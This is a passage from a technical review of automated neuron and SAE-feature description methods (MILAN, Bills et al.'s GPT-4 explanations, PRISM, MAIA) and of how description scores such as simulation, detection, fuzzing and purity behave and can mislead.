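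MILAN's phrases are short and typical. In 51,585 descriptions of units outside its training data, it used 1,002 different words and averaged 2.7 words per description. People used about 4,600 different words and averaged 4.5 per caption. MILAN has no fixed word list, but it used fewer different words than there are entries in Broden (1,197), the dictionary it was meant to improve on. It can combine words into phrases like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no dictionary has. But it tends to leave out rare words, probably because it chooses from only the 50 captions it rates most likely.

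MILAN also makes mistakes that missing words don't explain. Network Dissection had no label for "horizontal lines", so it used "crosswalk". MILAN has words for lines and their directions, but it described a unit that people called "horizontal lines" as "diagonal lines". It described another unit, active on sea life, as "similar color patterns", and a third, active on brass instruments among other things, as "noodle dishes".

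The descriptions also depend on which networks the training captions came from. Oikarinen and Weng compared several versions of MILAN on a network that recognises places. The version trained only on captions for ImageNet networks described a bus unit as "vehicles", which is true but too general. A version also trained on captions for places networks named buses. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both labelled another unit "attic", while one version of MILAN described it as "rooms" and the other as "windows". On an ImageNet network, a version trained only on places networks had trouble with concepts like spiders, presumably because its annotators had seldom needed the word. Oikarinen and Weng judged these descriptions themselves, from five pictures per unit, and looked at units that were easy to interpret. Their examples show that the training captions can change a description, but not how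 often this happens.

A rough description can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a network on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and then tested it on pictures with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Removing 13 of these units raised the network's accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. Removing units chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one percentage point.

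### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the explainer model to describe neurons in the subject model, GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019. The layers they studied contain 307,200 neurons.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random excerpts through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token for each neuron. GPT-4 received these as a long list, with one token and its activation on each line, and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. This account comes from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), for which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues reran the released code.

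OpenAI scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, then calculating the correlation with the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the project reports that over 1,000 neurons, only about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Larger explainer models scored higher than smaller ones, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

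OpenAI notes that a neuron with a low score may represent many concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word.

Bills and colleagues also tried adjusting the unit to suit the description. Atkinson and Feucht explain that Bills's team started with a random direction in layer 10, described it with GPT-4, adjusted it so that its activations better matched the description, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. This is a good way to find directions that GPT-4 can describe, but the high score comes partly from selecting directions that fit GPT-4's wording, so it doesn't show how much of the layer such descriptions could cover.

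### From neurons to SAE features

Paulo and colleagues adapted the pipeline to SAE features. Their research group, EleutherAI, put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. For each feature, the explainer model reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Each excerpt appears as normal text with markers around the activating tokens, followed by a list of activations. Paulo and colleagues usually draw the excerpts from the feature's whole range of activations, not just the strongest.

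They also compared descriptions from different sources.

| Source of the description | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| random description | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| a person | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The figures are medians. Detection measures how accurately a scorer model can use the description to tell which excerpts activate the feature, and 0.5 is chance. Simulation is the correlation that Bills and colleagues used. The two larger models matched people on detection, while people did better on simulation, though the people described only 100 features. Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. All three models date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to how current explainers compare with people.

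Similar scores also don't mean similar descriptions, as La Rosa and Gilpin's labels for image units showed.

### Where the wording comes from

The same excerpts can lead to better or worse descriptions depending on how the prompt presents them. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with ordinary text, followed by a list of the most activating tokens. Five of the authors rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but hardly changed with GPT-4 (4.37 and 4.40). At least for these models, a simpler prompt could make up for a weaker explainer. On randomly chosen neurons, GPT-3.5 with the new prompt got a simulation score of 0.125, about the same as GPT-4's 0.124, although the two samples of neurons were different.

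Prompts also show the explainer examples of good answers. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". This answer names a category of language and describes its tone. The instructions likewise ask for patterns found in language.

This may be why so many of the resulting descriptions are about grammar. Paulo and colleagues show eight descriptions of randomly selected features that were active on parts of one sentence, and all eight open by naming a part of speech (one starts with "Verbs and verb-related phrases"). Some of these features probably do respond to pronouns or verbs as such. But a prompt focused on topics, or on which words tend to come next, might have led to quite different descriptions of the same features. Paulo and colleagues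 varied parts of the prompt, such as whether it lists the activations, and found that the scores barely changed, but they did not compare the wording of the descriptions.

The excerpts are also only 32 tokens long, so they can't show a pattern that runs over a whole page, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss features of this kind. Rare features may not get a description at all, depending partly on the choice of text. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%.

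The description also depends on which of a feature's excerpts the explainer reads. For one feature, the excerpts with the strongest activations led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a description that covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff" and the television character Buffy. The second description was better at predicting which excerpts activate the feature, with a detection score of 0.93 against 0.74 for the first.

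This feature could count as polysemantic or monosemantic, depending on how it is described. A chemical buffer and Buffy are unrelated in meaning, but the words "buffer" and "Buffy" share four letters. If the feature mostly responds to those letters, "words containing 'buff'" would be a shorter description, and the feature would appear to detect one thing. The explainer described meanings instead, which made the feature look like a mixture.

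Drawing examples from the whole range can also make a description worse. For another feature, it produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, with a detection score of 0.54. Using only the strongest examples produced a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. On average the wider range scored slightly higher (0.74 against 0.72), but neither choice was better for every feature.

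### One description for each unit

In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer not to list several possible interpretations and allow it to ignore uninformative examples. This is sensible for a feature with one meaning, but if the feature has two, the explainer must leave one out or find a phrase broad enough for both. Either way, the single description makes the feature look monosemantic.

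MILAN described a unit active on dog faces and cupcakes but left out the cupcakes. The people who wrote its training captions were free to mention several things, so a more permissive instruction doesn't always prevent such omissions.

The excerpts given to the explainer can also leave out a unit's second meaning. Suppose that a tenth of the excerpts that activate a unit are about a second concept. The chance that five randomly chosen excerpts include none of these is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 40 excerpts, the chance falls to 1.5%. If the explainer is given only the five excerpts that activate the unit most strongly, even a concept that accounts for half of the activating excerpts could be missing if it activates the unit slightly less strongly than the other concept.

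### Several descriptions for each unit: PRISM

PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gives every unit five descriptions. It first runs web text through the subject model in 512-token excerpts and averages the unit's activation over each one. It then picks 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages. This sample covers much more than the five strongest excerpts, but it still leaves out the other 99%. La Rosa and colleagues found image units that respond to different subjects at lower activations.

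Next, a separate model turns each excerpt into an embedding, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts them into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and describes what they share. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues had tried smaller models but found their descriptions poor or generic.

PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a unit's five descriptions. A low score means that the descriptions differ, so the unit counts as more polysemantic.

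Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tested each description by generating new texts to fit it and measuring how strongly those texts activated the unit. The score below is the probability that such a text activates the unit more strongly than a control text does, with 0.5 for chance. The last column shows scores for methods that give each unit one description. For GPT-2 XL, those descriptions come from Bills and colleagues.

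| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the score of the best of PRISM's five descriptions, which is very high for neurons. But the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single one, even if all five are guesses. In a control experiment, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, as high as the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. PRISM's 0.85 is well above this control, so its descriptions contain information about the neurons. On average, though, each one is only about as good as the older single description, so the gain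 comes from having five of them.

PRISM can't determine how many concepts a unit responds to, because the number of groups is fixed. Every unit gets five descriptions, whether it responds to one concept or eight. The similarity score is supposed to identify units that respond to only one concept, since their five descriptions should be alike.

How similar the descriptions of a unit's clusters are depends on the clustering and on the model that writes them. The clustering compares whole excerpts, while a unit may respond to a single word or punctuation mark in each. For example, the excerpts for a unit that is active on commas might fall into five clusters, about cooking, law, football, software and travel. If the model describes every cluster as "commas", the unit looks monosemantic. If it writes "commas in recipes", "commas in legal documents" and so on, the descriptions are less similar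 and the unit looks more polysemantic.

Some evidence suggests that Gemini leans towards the second style. One of the paper's authors described the groups for six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The author often named a concept without its context, while Gemini wrote more and tended to add the context. The author's ratings of polysemanticity agreed well with PRISM's scores, but six units and one rater are too small a sample to be conclusive.

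Earlier work labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. These could be three separate concepts, or three ways of describing phrases like "a few years ago", which contain an article and a period of time and often introduce a personal story.

The polysemanticity scores showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. The SAE features from Gemma Scope had the most similar descriptions, so they count as the most monosemantic units in the comparison. Yet their descriptions scored 0.43 on average, which is below chance. Five similar descriptions are weak evidence that a feature has one meaning if they fail to predict what activates it, since the describing model may have repeated itself. Averaging over 512 tokens may partly explain the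 low score, because an SAE feature is often active on only a few of them.

### One neuron and several text collections

PRISM takes all its excerpts from one collection of web text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the collection. The last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron and looked for the sentences that most activated each neuron in four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from novels.

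Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. These sets suggest different meanings for the neuron, though each looks like good evidence for a clear meaning when seen alone.

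For each of 25 neurons, two annotators looked at the top ten sentences from each of the four collections separately. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections. The annotators could name any pattern they saw, so a limited word list can't explain the differences.

Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sentence sets for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues picked at random. This seems to conflict with the rotation experiment in Network Dissection, where random directions matched far fewer concepts than the original units did. However, the two studies used different networks and different tests. Network Dissection checks a label against the whole dataset, while these annotators looked at ten sentences per set. Zhou and colleagues had also noticed patterns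 in the top patches of some rotated units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between collections. They also allow for mistakes by the annotators. An explainer model that saw only the Quora questions would probably describe neuron 221 as responding to questions about songs, and those ten sentences would contain no evidence against that description.

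Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether particular words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This was true of 27% of the neuron-word pairs they tested in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia sets. For about 6% of pairs, the word became more common in both collections or less common in both, roughly twice what one would expect if the two collections had nothing in common. So some neurons seem to track something that holds across collections, though many patterns in one collection don't carry over to another.

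Pooling the collections would often not help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two collections and found that they overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences in a combined set would come from one collection, and the other's pattern would be lost. Sampling from each collection separately would avoid this.

The choice of text also affects how accurate the descriptions are. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method in which a language model summarises the short phrases that most activate a unit. Its developers tested it on artificial units built to respond to a known concept. It recovered the right description for 88% of them, but for only about 67% when the text collection was restricted.

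### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer that only reads a fixed set of examples can't test its own description. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, gives a vision-language model, GPT-4V, tools for running experiments. The model can view the images that most activate a unit, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and use the results to plan the next test. A system like this could test whether Mu and Andreas were right about their "vertical rails" unit. On artificial units with a known description, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

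These experiments widen the range of pictures more than the range of descriptions. MAIA can only test ideas that GPT-4V comes up with, so it may never test a pattern that has no familiar name. The image generator adds another bias. If it draws a pavement next to every fence, a unit that responds to pavements could get the description "fences". In the *Beyond Top Activations* comparison, MAIA's descriptions of real units did worse than CLIP-Dissect's single words.

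LINE, which also tests a language model's suggestions on generated images, widens the vocabulary beyond its starting list. But a concept that the image generator draws badly is unlikely to score high, even if it is the right one.

### Explainers trained to describe activations

Researchers can fine-tune a language model to write descriptions instead of only prompting a general one. Paulo and colleagues suggest using description scores as feedback for training explainers. An explainer trained this way wouldn't need human captions, and it might find wordings that no annotator or prompt writer had thought of. But training would reward any wording that helps the scorer model, including wording that means little to a person. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues had a similar worry about GPT-4's descriptions, and checked that people also preferred the ones with higher scores.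 This check would matter more for a trained explainer, because training would keep pushing it towards whatever scores well.

The subject model can also describe its own features. Paulo and colleagues mention a method in which researchers ask the model what a placeholder word means, insert a feature's activation at that word's position, and use the model's answer as the description. This avoids the problems with top excerpts and text collections because nobody has to choose example texts. But the description is limited to words the subject model would produce itself, and a small model may be able to represent something that it can't put into words.

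## How descriptions are scored, and what the scores depend on

Training an explainer on its scores only helps if the scores measure the right thing. A description's score measures how well one scorer model can use that description to predict the unit's activations on one set of inputs. Researchers often treat the score as a measure of how interpretable the unit is. A low score can mean the unit has no clear meaning, but it can also come from a poor description, a weak scorer or an unlucky choice of inputs.

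### Four ways to score a description

*Simulation* is the method that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. With a for the real activation on a token, p for the one that the scorer model predicts from the description, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²)

The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and around 0 if they have no linear relation.

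Paulo and colleagues argue that because SAE features are so often inactive, predicting whether a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly it activates. For their *detection* score, the scorer has to identify which excerpts activate the feature, but not which tokens. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

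Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree in an informative way. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in legal documents, and its description is just "the word 'the'". The description scores well on fuzzing because the marks in the activating excerpts are on "the" and most marks in the other excerpts are not. It scores badly on detection because nearly every excerpt contains the word.

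Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare these three scores with a fourth, *purity*. The scorer rates each excerpt 0 if it doesn't express the described concept, 1 if it does so vaguely and 2 if it does so clearly. The researchers drop the excerpts rated 1 and rank the rest by the unit's activation. Purity is the average precision of this ranking. At each excerpt with the concept, they calculate the share of excerpts up to and including that one that have it, then average these shares. If only the first and third of three excerpts have the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A description that is clearly true of every excerpt gets a perfect 1, no matter how uninformative it is about the unit.

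Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores that don't need a model to answer questions. The first uses a small encoder to check whether the description's embedding is closer to the embeddings of activating excerpts than to those of other excerpts. The second measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text of the activating excerpts, and it agreed least with the other scores.

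### Words that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues fit most existing evaluations, for both images and text, into one framework. Each evaluation uses two lists with one number per input. The *activation vector* a contains the unit's activations, and the *concept vector* c contains the concept's presence in each input, according to annotations, human raters or a model. A metric s computes a score, s(a, c), from the two lists. In simulation, for example, c contains the scorer's predictions and s is the correlation.

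Two metrics show how a score can miss a bad label. *Recall* is the share of the unit's activating inputs that contain the concept. *Precision* is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Some papers swap the two names. The values for the invented pets unit from the first section are as follows.

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
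| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Probably the most common way to check a label is to show people the pictures that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall. For the pets unit, raters would see two dogs and a cat, and "animal" fits all three as well as "pet" does. They would not see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which would count against "animal".

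Several of the human checks in earlier sections have this weakness. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted pictures per unit, and Oikarinen and Weng set their cutoff for CLIP-Dissect using ratings of the top ten pictures. The same weakness may also explain why "bird" did so well in La Rosa and Gilpin's study. Every picture showed a bird, but participants still gave the highest rating for matching the highlighted areas to the method that often returned "bird".

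To find metrics without such a bias, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests. Both start from a correct concept vector, in which a 1 means the concept is present. The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of the ones to imitate a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds ones at random until there are twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to fall for over 90% of units in each test, both for real units in eight settings covering vision and language and for idealised units that match a concept perfectly.

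Only five of the 18 metrics passed. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
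| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is the chance that an input on which the unit is active has a higher concept value than one on which it is inactive. Inverse AUC, which INVERT uses, swaps the roles of unit and concept. Of the five metrics not in the table, three failed and two were inconclusive. One of the inconclusive metrics, inverse AUPRC, is the same calculation as purity.

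Most of the failures occur because units are usually active on few inputs and concepts usually appear in few. Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label is wrong on half the inputs it covers, and its IoU is 10/20, or 0.5. But its accuracy is 99.9%, because it is also right about the 9,980 inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, the average of its accuracy on the active inputs (10 of 10) and on the inactive ones (9,980 of 9,990). A perfect label would score 1, so the difference is too small to notice in practice.

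The *top-and-random* row matters most for language models. Excerpts that activate a unit are so rare that a random sample might contain none. Researchers who use simulation therefore usually mix the most activating excerpts with random ones, which saves money but makes the score behave more like recall. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, the extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of units, down from 99.9%. In a separate experiment on units whose concept was known, they measured how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88, and the top-and-random version got 0.66. They think this is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found so many errors in descriptions that Bills and colleagues' method had scored very highly.

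The tests are a minimum requirement. They assume the concept vector is correct before the deletions and additions, so they don't cover mistakes by the scorer. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random additions with real broader categories, which may better resemble the way a real description is too broad, and got essentially the same results.

### Near misses

Paulo and colleagues point out that detection measures both precision and recall, because it includes excerpts that don't activate the feature. How much precision affects the score depends on which excerpts those are. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten at random for each feature. Suppose a feature is active only on dogs, the description is "animals", and 1% of random excerpts mention some other animal. The chance that none of the ten does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and in that case "animals" would score as well as "dogs". Excerpts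 about cats and horses would reveal the difference.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar criticism from 2024, that automated scores depend too much on recall and so reward broad descriptions, even inaccurate ones.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found high-scoring features that often fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts but no description, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A description that sums up the activating excerpts for one of these features also fits many texts that don't activate it.

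To check whether the new texts were good imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare some of them with real activating excerpts, without telling the raters which was which. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. The imitations were therefore convincing to people. The features may be responding to some distinction that people don't see in the excerpts, or they may just be unreliable.

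In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the model an automatically written description of the feature, but the texts it then produced were less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to the descriptions being too general, as one would expect when scores rarely penalise breadth.

### Testing a label on generated images

In CoSy, Kopf and colleagues test a label by using an image generator to make a set of images from it, for example 50. They record the unit's activations on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, then compare the two sets with two scores. The first is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph, which is the inverse AUC from the table above. The second is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control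 photographs.

This method can test any phrase, even one for which no annotated pictures exist, and it tests each label on pictures that weren't used to choose it. In a check on output units, whose classes are known, correct labels averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

CoSy is biased towards narrow labels, the opposite of the bias in ratings of top pictures. If the label for the pets unit is "animal", the generator will draw lions and frogs that don't activate the unit, and the score will fall. If the label is "dog", every generated picture will activate the unit, and the score will be nearly perfect even though the label leaves out cats. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this results from how the concept vector is built. Only the generated pictures count as containing the concept, although some control pictures contain it too, so the vector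 already has missing labels. The metric therefore has to ignore missing labels, which means it can't penalise a narrow label.

The PRISM scores in the previous section have the same limitation, because they also compare generated texts with control texts. Five narrow descriptions could all score well without covering most of what a unit responds to. One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine them into an F1 score, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does.

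Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare labelling methods on hidden units in six networks. The average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage. On the convolutional networks, CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT when the comparison used average activations instead of AUC.

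MILAN scores low partly because it produces phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to depict. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable anyway, which is a fair objection to "similar patterns". But "white areas" is clear to a person and could accurately describe a unit in an early layer. CoSy therefore favours vocabularies of things that are easy to draw, which adds to any bias the labelling method already had. This may be one reason all the methods scored lower in early layers.

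### Scoring without reading the description

A good score ought to depend on the description, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the test items can reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of SAE features, stores the results of fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 Small. Its activating excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is the most active in 91% of them. The marks therefore nearly always include the ninth token in these excerpts and nearly always leave it out in the others.

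Chen compared the stored results for 500 random features with a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the models on only about half of the runs. A second rule, which only counts the marks, doesn't depend on where they are and scored 0.969.

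The models didn't necessarily use these shortcuts. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each scorer). But a score of 0.838 is much less impressive when a rule that ignores the description can score 0.97.

Simulation has a similar problem. Chen looked at 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had described. Each neuron's file lists the most activating excerpts first, so a rule can predict activity on the first five excerpts and no activity on the rest. This rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Much of a score based on top-activating and random excerpts can come from telling the two kinds apart, without knowing which tokens matter.

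Chen recommends reporting each score alongside two baselines, the score of the best rule that ignores the description and the score when descriptions are shuffled so that each feature gets one written for a different feature. On excerpts cut at random places, a commercial scorer called Jev reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That gap is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about the features.

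### How much the pipeline moves the score

Even if a score does depend on the description, it may change when researchers alter something that should make no difference. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash normally wrote each description from ten activating excerpts of 32 tokens and then also scored it. In each experiment the researchers changed one part of this pipeline:

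- the text corpus (the Pile, a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained; C4, which is web text; Wikipedia; or computer code)
- the random draw of ten excerpts from a feature's top 100, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They aimed for about 250 features per experiment, though some had fewer. To measure how far a feature keeps its score, they used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

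ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance due to stable differences between features. V_within is the variance among the scores the same feature gets when part of the pipeline changes. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the variance reflects stable differences between features. The researchers call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and anything under 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero if a feature's scores differ from each other as much as from other features' scores.

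In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

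Changing the explainer affects detection scores only slightly more than paraphrasing does, but it affects simulation scores much more than paraphrasing does. The two explainers' descriptions must therefore differ in ways that affect token-by-token predictions. For instance, one might name the topic of the excerpts while the other names the words that activate the feature.

Changing the corpus or the draw affects simulation, detection and purity scores far more than changing the explainer does. For fuzzing, the draw and the explainer have about equal effects. Low agreement between corpora is not always a fault, because a feature may really be easier to describe in Wikipedia articles than in computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

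The draw has a large, unjustified effect on which features get the highest simulation scores. The top ten features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten of another, so anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single run could get a completely different list from the next.

Some of this instability may be particular to the experiment. With 239 features, independent random draws should have almost the same average simulation score, but the averages for the five draws on Pythia were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The averages for Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, which puts the draws in the same order. The draws must therefore have differed systematically, perhaps because a shared random seed picked the same ranks for every feature. This difference lowers the ICC, but it can't by itself explain why the top ten changed, because a shift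 that is equal for all features doesn't change their order.

The simulation test may also have been unusually noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as predicting the activation on each token, but the prompt in their appendix is for a single number per text. If they used that prompt, each correlation came from a handful of numbers instead of hundreds.

The detection and fuzzing results should be read with similar caution. With ten activating and ten random excerpts, a single changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation between features was about 0.05, so one answer could move a feature from average to about one standard deviation above average. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 throughout, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers conclude that fuzzing is unreliable, but scores this close to chance leave few real differences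 between features for any test to reproduce. Fuzzing might be more reliable on Neuronpedia's features, where scores averaged 0.84, unless the shortcuts that Chen found are responsible for the high scores.

### Differences between SAE designs

Researchers often use these scores to decide which kind of SAE has more interpretable features. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three designs and estimated how much each factor contributes to the variance in the scores.

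| Factor | Share of variance, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 23–60% |
| Draw | 8–63% |
| Explainer | 5–11% |
| Paraphrase | 4–57% |
| SAE design | 0–15% |

The ranges cover the four scores and both models. The high figures for paraphrasing come from fuzzing; its share for the other scores is between 4% and 13%. The shares for each score add up to about 100% but leave out differences between individual features, so they only show how large the five factors are relative to each other. The paper's main text gives 11% as the highest share for SAE design, but its detailed results give 15% for detection on Apertus, with a 95% interval from 9% to 23%. SAE design's share is 3% or less in every other case.

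Even the 15% may have little to do with the SAE's design. On Apertus, detection averaged 0.70 for the BatchTopK design and 0.62 for the other two. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, with descriptions by Gemini Flash. One SAE's score can therefore differ between experiments as much as scores differ between designs, probably because the experiments selected features or excerpts differently.

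*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* likewise reports that automated scores seldom separate SAE designs, and quotes members of Anthropic's team as finding that most variants perform about equally. The designs may be equally interpretable, or the scores may be too noisy to show a difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws before comparing designs, and treat the result with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

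### Similar texts and different scores

To test whether changes in the descriptions explained the changes in scores, van der Ben and colleagues embedded the descriptions and measured how similar they were. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.94 between paraphrases, about 0.88 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.83 between corpora. Changing the draw affected the scores much more than changing the explainer did, even though it changed the descriptions less.

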